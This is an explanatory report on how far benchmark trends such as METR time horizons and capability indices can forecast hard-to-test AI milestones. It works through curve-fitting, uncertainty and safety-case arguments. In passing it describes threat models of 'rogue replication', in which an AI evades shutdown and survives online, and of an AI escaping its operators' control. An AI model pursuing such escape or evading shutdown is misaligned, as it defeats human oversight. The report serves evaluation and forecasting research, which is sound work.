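# How far benchmark trends can be trusted to forecast AI capabilities that are hard to test

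## What it means to forecast a capability that cannot be tested

Capability forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and when. Researchers usually give successive models the same tests, plot the scores against the models' release dates, and extend the trend. They then use the projected score to argue that models will have some broader real-world ability. People most want such forecasts for abilities that nobody can test safely, cheaply or in time, such as automating AI research or surviving on the internet while humans try to shut the system down.

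In November 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It wanted to know whether models that OpenAI might develop over the next six months could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, compared with researchers who have no AI help. METR treats that ability as a precursor to AI systems taking power from humans. No test shows this ability, but METR could have the model attempt 170 software tasks, most of which skilled people had also completed while being timed. From the results, it estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. At a 50% success rate, the estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes. That figure is for one model in one month, and it doesn't measure how fast a laboratory works.

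So METR relied on argument. It extended the trend in time horizons on aggressive assumptions, which gave a ceiling of under 20 hours, and then considered what a tenfold speed-up would require. METR judged that, in at least some areas, reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time that writing it would have taken. If so, the speed-up in those areas stays below ten as long as a person checks the work, however fast the AI writes. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires engineering with almost no oversight, which METR thought unlikely from models that would still fail at least half of all 20-hour tasks. It said it could not rule out a break in the trend.

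A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. A milestone is a capability in the world, rather than a test score, whose arrival someone is forecasting; here it is the tenfold speed-up. Extrapolation means extending a curve that fits past measurements beyond the range of the data. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the example of MMLU, an exam across 57 subjects, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU in 2020, and GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. Many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s.

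Direct evidence is an observation of the system doing, or failing to do, the thing in question. A heuristic argument is an estimate based on known mechanisms and stated assumptions, and it is weaker than a proof or a direct test. METR's point about the time it takes to check code is a heuristic argument.

### Why some milestones resist testing

The most obvious obstacle is that the system does not exist yet. METR's question concerned models that OpenAI had not yet built, and even the tests for them were mostly missing. To show what a task of more than 20 hours might look like, METR listed five examples, but two were entirely hypothetical and three were in various stages of construction. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on two of them, a program that tells the user when and where to stargaze and a text adventure game, and it failed all five attempts at each. These failures are direct evidence about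 the November 2025 model but only indirect evidence about its successors.

Other tests would be dangerous to run. The same METR evaluation considered "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, and evades shutdown. A faithful test would release a model onto the internet with fraud investigators and police pursuing it, and a model that passed would already be out of its testers' control. Evaluators use substitutes instead. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify the claim that an advanced system is safe, calls them proxy tasks. A red team, whose members play the attacker, designs tasks so that a model unable to do them could not carry out the dangerous plan either. These tests are reliable only if the red team chose the tasks well, because a model may fail them and still find a way to carry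 out the plan that nobody on the team thought of.

A third difficulty is that measuring a speed-up takes time, because it is a ratio between two rates and each must be observed for long enough to estimate it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported, METR found that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate required a year of new models and a longer period of old ones, so it came too late for anyone who had to decide in October 2025 whether to prepare for the acceleration. It also measures only the growth of scores, so AI's contribution to the research still has to be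 inferred.

Direct tests can also be too expensive. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which METR set six AI models to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model in as little time as possible, with up to $10,000 in compute and operating costs for each run. The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, cut the training time by about 1 and 1.5 percent. METR estimated that a one-percent gain would cost roughly $2,500 if humans produced it, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. These costs were for one small project with a built-in measure of progress. To test a tenfold acceleration directly, a developer would have to run a whole research program twice, once with the AI and once without, and seems unlikely to pay for the slower run.

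Some capabilities show only in deployment. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* recounts a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. The tools slowed the developers down by 19%, but the developers believed that AI had made them 20% more productive. Models of that time already had time horizons of about an hour on METR's benchmark, so neither the scores nor the users' impressions would have predicted the result. The trial is out of date for current models, but self-reports have not become much easier to use as evidence. In METR's 2026 investigation, Anthropic staff with access to the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered those polls very weak evidence, according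 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because one person's gain in speed does not carry over to a whole company.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a reason to expect such gaps. Benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas a task at work often depends on other tasks and other people, and its goal may change halfway through. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal OpenAI and Google data to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in real research work than benchmark extrapolations imply, and that the gap is growing. He uses little if any data from Anthropic, which he says has not published equally detailed figures.

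### Four links from a score to a milestone

Without direct evidence, a forecaster has to rely on four claims at once:

1. The measure tracks a real ability, and not merely skill at the test.
2. The curve continues through the forecast period.
3. The projected level corresponds to the milestone.
4. Nothing outside the curve intervenes.

Critics of METR's chart mostly attack the claim that it measures a real ability. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites differences between the test and the workplace that METR had listed: a computer scores every task, no task involves other agents, few involve a scarce resource, and few penalize mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The list doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because if models do worse in messy settings than on clean tasks, their scores can still serve as a rough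 ceiling on what they can do outside the test. METR uses the scores this way.

Whether the trend continues depends partly on which trend is meant. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max landed between the predictions of two trends, one in which the time horizon doubles every seven months and a more recent one in which it doubles every four, and the result was statistically compatible with both. The choice of trend makes a modest difference to a forecast six months ahead, but over two years the faster trend gives a time horizon about six times as long.

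In this report, threshold mapping means the step from a projected level to a milestone, and METR's argument about checking code concerns this step. Task length may be the wrong measure for some milestones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update found some capabilities still growing exponentially, but that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. A laboratory that wants to automate its research needs the judgment to design useful evaluations as well as working code.

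Outside events can make a capability arrive earlier or later than forecast. METR said that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power could lead to faster progress than it projected. It also asked OpenAI whether the company knew of any technique or internal tool that METR had not seen and that drastically improved the model's performance. OpenAI gave assurances, which METR did not independently verify. A developer may also choose to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to do so.

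Doubt multiplies along a chain like this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives each of the four claims an 80% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

If a forecaster's argument depends on four independent claims and she is 80% confident in each, the chance that all four are true is about 41%, so she should bet against the argument as a whole. At 90% confidence per claim, that chance rises to about 66%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, she needs to be nearly 99% sure of each claim.

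The 41% figure assumes for convenience that the four claims are independent. That is probably false, because a benchmark that measures the wrong thing will usually make the threshold mapping wrong too. If nobody knows how often the claims fail together, the probability that all four hold can lie anywhere from 20%, if no two ever fail together, to 80%, if all four always do. The 41% also leaves out the chance that the milestone arrives on schedule in a way the argument missed. If the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of that whenever at least one claim fails, her overall probability is 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.3, or about 59%.

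### Dating an arrival and ruling one out

Forecasters use these chains in two ways. One is to estimate when a capability will arrive. Sarma and colleagues do this when they write that AI agents could carry out weeklong subprojects by the late 2020s if the seven-month doubling holds, or as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if the faster trend persists. Such a forecast should give a range of dates with probabilities attached, and it should be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. A forecast that is off by a year may still be useful.

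A wrong forecast date does harm whether it is too late or too early. If the milestone comes before the forecast date, Sarma and colleagues warn, dangerous capabilities may go into use without safeguards. If it comes long after, preparation will have taken resources away from present problems, and premature rules may have favored large incumbents and discouraged research, a loss that nobody can measure. The harm from an early arrival is easier to picture, but they also point out that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution. They recommend measures that are useful across many possible dates.

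Ruling out an arrival means claiming that the milestone will not be reached before a stated date, which is a narrower and more demanding claim. METR's six-month question was of this kind, so METR projected an upper bound instead of the most likely value. A false all-clear is the more serious error here, because a developer who relies on it continues training or releases a model without the protections that the capability would require, whereas a false alarm causes delay and costs money. *Safety Cases* describes how a developer makes such a claim about its own system. In an "inability argument", the developer must show that the system fails the proxy tasks even after training aimed at them, and that it will keep failing them throughout deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will depend on these arguments, and that developers will need other arguments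 once their models cross the thresholds of dangerous capability.

If a benchmark overstates the models' ability, a forecaster will date the milestone too early, but ruling the milestone out becomes safer, because the models' true ability is even further below the ceiling. Only errors that understate the danger can make an all-clear wrong. If half of each 20% doubt in the invented example is about errors of that kind, the all-clear has about a 66% chance of being correct, which is far too low for a decision about catastrophic risk. An evaluator can allow for such errors by setting the ceiling high and looking for a milestone that would need much more ability than that, so that a moderate error anywhere in the chain would not change the conclusion.

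A developer can also rule out a capability correctly but on weak evidence. Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 risk report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations. It called the evidence in the report inadequate. The staff survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

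METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration well before full automation. Six months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported METR's judgment that the company's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A twofold speedup is far short of a tenfold one or full automation. But a reader who had assumed that the pace would not change much without full automation would have been wrong within the year, and could not have found this out from published evidence alone, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found informative.

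## Choosing the measure to extend

A forecaster can extend the trend in models' raw benchmark scores, their time horizons, or a capability index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The choice changes the shape of the curve. Over the same years, time horizons have grown exponentially, while capability indices have risen in roughly a straight line.

### Raw scores and log-odds

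A benchmark score must lie between 0% and 100%, so a straight line through rising scores will eventually fail. The best MMLU score rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023, and extending that line another three years would have given about 130%.

The usual remedy is to convert percentages into log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. At 73% the odds are 2.7 and the log-odds 1, and at 88% the odds are 7.3 and the log-odds 2. The steps from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% are therefore equal in log-odds, although the first covers 23 percentage points and the second 15. Two more steps of the same size lead to 95% and 98%. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), converts log-odds back into percentages. Its graph is an S-curve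 that flattens towards 0 and 1, so a straight line in log-odds never gives a score below 0% or above 100%.

Repeating MMLU's three-year gain in log-odds gives a forecast of 98% for 2026. That score is at least possible, but it may still be too high, because the conversion to log-odds assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that errors in a benchmark can keep every model below 100%, and that guessing earns 25% on four-option questions.

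A raw score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects. The best public scaffold for the same model reached 62.2%. A curve that mixes scaffolds may therefore reflect engineers getting better at using models as well as improvements in the models themselves.

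### Scores that jump

Some scores stay near zero through several generations of models and then rise sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls abilities "emergent" if smaller models lack them and larger ones have them. If such jumps reflect how models learn, a curve fitted to the smaller models' scores would not predict them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule often produces the jump. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and only a fully correct answer earns credit. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, its expected score is p¹⁰. As p rises from 50% to 80%, 90% and 95%, the expected score rises from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 60%. The model improves gradually, but a chart of its scores stays almost flat and then rises sharply.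 When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, most of the suddenness disappeared.

Removing the jump did not make benchmark scores easy to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied multiple-choice tests. The probability that a model gives to the right answer improves fairly regularly with scale, but whether the model picks that answer also depends on how much probability it gives to each wrong option, and that is harder to forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Averages over many tests are better behaved. For frontier models, Pimpale and colleagues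 found that two broad measures of ability were close to linear in both release date and the logarithm of training compute, with an R² of at least 0.91. (R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for.)

Partial credit is the better choice for fitting a curve, but the milestone may be all-or-nothing. An AI system that carries out nine of the ten steps needed to escape its operators' control has not escaped. If the steps are independent and equally hard, a model that succeeds at 80% of steps completes a ten-step plan about a tenth of the time, and one that succeeds at 93% completes it about half the time. A forecaster can extrapolate the success rate per step and convert it into a success rate for the whole plan, so a smooth measure can still predict a milestone that arrives suddenly. The conversion depends on the assumption that failures are independent, which doesn't hold for a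 model that can notice and repair its mistakes.

### Time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon to escape the limits of a percentage. They borrowed from item response theory, a branch of educational statistics that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. METR changes one thing: it takes a task's difficulty from the time that skilled people need for it, and estimates only the ability of the model. The chance that a model completes a task is

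p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is a slope that determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%.

Claude Opus 4.6 shows how this works in practice. METR has a model attempt each of about 230 tasks several times, typically eight, and scores every attempt as a pass or a failure. It then finds the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes, and the figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The general formula for the horizon at success rate p is

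h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Solving for the slope gives β = ln 4 / ln(719/70) ≈ 0.595. With both values in hand, the model's predicted success is 81% on a one-hour task, 66% on a four-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. For a month of work, 167 hours, the formula gives 17%, but no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so nothing checks that last number.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about 12 hours. The model usually finishes them much sooner, and the figure does not mean that it can work alone for 12 hours. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the model's chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third,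 always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The assumed curve can also lower a model's 50% horizon when its results improve. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A few such failures flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. METR also found that giving all models the same slope best predicted results on unseen tasks. With that shared slope, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of a little over 8 hours.

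The tasks matter even more than the curve. Leaving out the minority of tasks that METR has made public lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removes a handful of AI research tasks on which the model did well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the original suite that are between one and four hours long, the range in which the horizons of the best models of 2025 fell. The larger suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of these and used estimates for the others.

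The measured length of a task also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on a small set of jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents' results were in line with the contractors' times. A "two-hour task" therefore takes a capable newcomer two hours, but could take someone who knows the project only minutes.

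Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single value, because models share many of these errors. If the suite's four-hour tasks happen to be easy, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth from one model to the next changes much less. This reasoning is weaker for the longest tasks, which affect the newer models' horizons but hardly affect the older ones'. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the paper's main authors complains that many readers overstate how precise the measurements are.

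*How to game the METR plot* makes the more basic criticism that the horizon may add little to plain accuracy. This is partly right, because every model attempts the same tasks, and the number it passes largely determines its horizon. But a forecaster can compare a horizon in hours of human work with a real job, while 60% accuracy on a private set of tasks is hard for an outsider to interpret.

### Capability indices

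A single benchmark can separate models only within a narrow range of ability, and few models from 2020 and 2026 have scores on the same tests. Capability indices get around this by linking tests through the models they have in common. For example, if a 2023 model has scores on both an easy benchmark used for a 2020 model and a hard one used for a 2026 model, its two scores connect the older model with the newer one.

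Ho and colleagues, a team from the research institute Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their equation is close to METR's:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores at once, without using human times, release dates or computing power.

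The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because the differences stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so someone has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a set of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so one unit is the gain in capability that takes a model from 50% to 73% on WinoGrande. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

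The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same equation with different anchors. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the scale is fixed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. The effect of a point on a test score depends on the test's slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch refits the index as new results come in, so a model's score can change even if the model hasn't been changed or retested.

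To give their units some meaning, Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's horizons. They fitted the relation on about 60% of the models that both had measured and checked it on the others, with an R² of 0.85. Among individual benchmarks with enough data for the comparison, the median was 0.62. The fitted relation is

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58),

which, in minutes, gives GPT-5 about three hours, compared with METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. Each additional 0.19 units of capability doubles the horizon. A straight line in the index and an exponential in time horizons are thus roughly the same trend on two scales.

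An index describes each model with one number, so it can't capture differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues' fit predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The problem is greater when people are compared with models. Most people do almost perfectly on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single ranking of people and models can be correct for both tests.

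*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates four abilities, or axes, for each model. The four axes predicted held-out scores far better than one did. How models compared with humans also depended heavily on the axis, since models had passed every group of human experts on scientific knowledge but not yet on abstract puzzles. But the four-axis version was hard to fit. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and the fit became stable only after they added several assumptions, including an expectation that each new model in a family would improve on the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently enough to move some forecast dates by years.

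### What goes on the horizontal axis

Most charts plot a measure against release date, which is a proxy for the combined effect of better algorithms and larger training runs. If developers cut back on either, a curve extrapolated by date will still rise. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is closer to a cause. However, developers no longer disclose it for most frontier models, and it excludes refinement after the main training run and the compute used to produce answers.

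A third possibility is to predict a benchmark score from another score. Pimpale and colleagues compared such two-step methods with one-step methods, which go straight from date or compute to the benchmark. If x is the date or the logarithm of compute and y is the benchmark score, a one-step method fits

y = σ(ax + b).

A two-step method first fits a straight line from x to an intermediate score z, and then an S-curve from z to the benchmark:

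z = cx + d, then y = σ(ez + f).

Substituting the line into the S-curve gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f), which has the same shape as the one-step curve. The two-step method is therefore no more flexible, but it can use more data. The S-curve from z to y can be fitted to every model, whereas the line from x to z is fitted only to models that were at the frontier when they appeared.

The study tried two intermediate scores. The first was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. A model's rating rises when it beats highly rated rivals. Elo has no ceiling, but a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool. The second score was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. PC-1 stops rising once models master all its benchmarks.

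To compare the methods, they ran a hindcast, a test that uses only the data available at some past date. They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the oldest group, and predicted the next. They then added that group to the fitting data and repeated the process. The table gives the typical error for frontier models across six benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Horizontal axis | One step | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
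|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

The gap between 8.2 and 9.5 means little because few models were at the frontier. The advantage of predicting in two steps instead of one is clearer for dates than for compute, where going through Elo made the predictions much worse. When the researchers predicted scores for all models using each model's actual PC-1, the error was 6.8 points, compared with 14.6 using release date alone. A model's results on other tests are the best guide to its score on a given test, but nobody has those results for a model that does not exist yet, whereas its release date can be assumed. To forecast 2026 scores, the researchers predicted Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo, because almost every public frontier model had an Elo rating.

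### Whether the intervals mean anything

Some critics reject all of these vertical axes. They argue that benchmarks can rank models but, unlike a thermometer, can't measure the size of the differences between them. In their view, it therefore makes no sense to ask whether progress is speeding up or how far there is to go. The equal steps in log-odds come from the choice of a logistic curve, and another S-curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently.

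How much progress time horizons show depends on the scale used. In METR's original measurements, GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds and o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. On the newer suite, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719 minutes. The ten months from o3 to Opus 4.6 brought more than five times as much progress as the six years from GPT-2 to o3 if capability grows in proportion to minutes, but less than a quarter as much if it grows in proportion to doublings. The measurements don't establish which scale is right. Part of the exponential trend may come from how long people take on harder tasks, if the time they need multiplies with each equal step in difficulty.

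Epoch AI takes the opposite view of its own index in its *FAQ*, where it says that a 10-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It concedes that other things people care about may not increase linearly with the index. The critics answer that even this limited claim depends on every benchmark's curve having the same shape, apart from a shift and a stretch. They also note that people design new benchmarks to separate the current models, so the measure changes along with the capabilities it measures.

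This objection matters less than it seems for dating a milestone. Suppose a forecaster expects trouble when models reach a horizon of one month. She can plot the horizon in minutes and extend an exponential, or plot its logarithm and extend a straight line, and both reach the threshold on the same day. She needs a measure that ranks models correctly and has moved regularly with time, and a threshold on the same scale. The measure's units don't have to be units of capability. The scale does affect which curve looks simplest, and so which one she is tempted to extend, but she can test that choice with a hindcast.

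The objection has more force against claims that progress has accelerated, because a gentle upward bend can disappear on another scale. A sharp kink is more robust, since smoothly stretching the vertical axis changes the slopes on both sides but doesn't remove the kink. It can still be an artefact if the scale switches from one kind of test to another at that point. METR's suite combines single-step tasks of up to 30 seconds with much longer projects, and indices combine older question-and-answer tests with newer tests of reasoning. If the newer tests separate models more sharply, steady improvement can seem to speed up when models move from one kind to the other. Two measures that both show a kink in 2024 may therefore share a flaw, which matters when deciding whether to extend the recent trend or the longer one.

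### Matching the measure to the milestone

Raw scores, converted to log-odds, are a good measure to extend when the milestone closely resembles a benchmark. For example, to forecast when models will reliably fix well-described bugs in open-source software, a forecaster should use scores on tests made of such bugs. Adding chemistry questions would not help. The forecast can only cover a short period, because the method works only while scores are well away from both ends of the scale.

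The time horizon is a convenient measure for the automation of software or AI research because people already describe such work in days and weeks. Forecasters then need to choose the success rate as carefully as the task length. For models up to early 2025, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, and for Opus 4.6 it is about ten times shorter. A laboratory that can easily check results and discard the failures may find the 50% horizon sufficient, but one that wants to leave an AI system unsupervised needs a higher success rate. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

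A capability index is most useful for questions about models in general, such as how long one developer takes to match another, or how current progress compares with progress several years ago. It is a poor guide to a milestone that depends on one specialized skill, because a model can be excellent at that skill and still have a modest index score.

Surviving on the internet against opposition requires several skills together. A system that writes superb code but cannot earn money or avoid detection will not last long. In an index, and in the four-axis version, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. The developers of the four-axis version also tried a model in which a test demands all its skills at once, but the fit would not converge. For a milestone like this, forecasters do better to track each necessary skill on its own curve and watch the one furthest behind.

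## Fitting the curve and stating the error

After choosing a measure, a forecaster needs a starting value, a growth rate and a shape for the curve. We can see how much each matters by forecasting when the best model's 50% time horizon will reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work. The forecast date applies only to tasks like METR's, and Naam's data suggest that models manage much shorter tasks in real research.

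### Five doublings

In METR's table of January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. A working month is 10,020 minutes. If the horizon grows exponentially, the number of doublings still to come is

log₂(10,020 / 320) ≈ 4.97,

and the wait is that number times the doubling time. METR's doubling time depends on which models go into the fit. It is 196.5 days for all models since 2019, 130.8 days for models since 2023, and 88.6 days for models since 2024. The starting value is uncertain as well, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The table gives the date of a one-month horizon for each combination.

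| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Starting from 170 min | Starting from 320 min | Starting from 729 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | late January 2029 | late July 2028 | early December 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | early January 2028 | early September 2027 | early April 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | late April 2027 | early February 2027 | late October 2026 |

If the starting value is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date moves by one doubling time. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 spans a factor of 4.3, or 2.1 doublings, which is six months at the shortest doubling time and more than a year at the longest. The choice of doubling time matters more, since it moves the date in the middle column by almost 18 months.

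Most of the known flaws in the measurements have smaller effects. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent horizons by up to a quarter. The correction lowers the starting value by at most a third of a doubling, which delays the date by up to one month at the fastest pace or two at the slowest. METR also suspects that it overestimates the length of its longest tasks. One rough adjustment for this lowers the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. A 30% reduction would delay the date by another six to fourteen weeks.

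METR's fit treats the human time for each task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Including people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the example, that factor corresponds to three and a half to eight months of growth. The analysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR assumes, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

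A forecaster can also restart the forecast from a newer model. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early February 2026, and its corrected horizon is 719 minutes, which leaves 3.8 doublings. The three dates become January 2027, June 2027 and February 2028. The fast trend's date became only one month earlier and the slow trend's five months earlier, because the new result was much closer to what the fast trend had predicted. One model is weak evidence when its horizon is uncertain by a factor of two.

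### How far back to look

METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. The slope of the line is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time in days is one divided by the slope. The choice of data window determines which points the line is fitted to.

Fitting the trend over a long window averages out scores that were high or low by chance, but it assumes the same process has been at work since 2019. The oldest models also strongly affect the slope, because points at the far end of a line have the most leverage on it. METR could not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on its newer suite, so the 196.5-day figure combines their old results with new results for later models.

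A fit to a short window picks up a change of pace sooner, but it uses fewer models. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. Starting from 320 minutes, that range alone puts the forecast date anywhere from May 2027 to February 2028. METR's table gives no interval for the fit since 2024. Forecasters also usually choose the window after looking at the chart. If they start it where the points seem to bend upwards, and the bend is partly luck, the fitted rate will be too fast.

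Changing the tasks can move the rate about as much as changing the window. The doubling time since 2023 was 165.3 days on METR's older suite and is 130.8 days on the newer one. The new tasks lowered METR's horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper. With the old doubling time and the old Opus 4.5 horizon of 289 minutes, the trend reaches the working month in March 2028 instead of September 2027. METR thinks that the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that neither trend is a mistake.

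*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason to distrust the shortest window. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using a flexible curve instead. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

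This matters for the fit since 2024. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on METR's newer suite. Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes is six doublings longer, and more than two and a half of those doublings lie in the flat stretch. The next five doublings, which would bring the horizon to a working month, all lie beyond it. If Fithian is right and the straight part of the curve continues past the longest tasks, a doubling time of 88.6 days is probably too short for those five.

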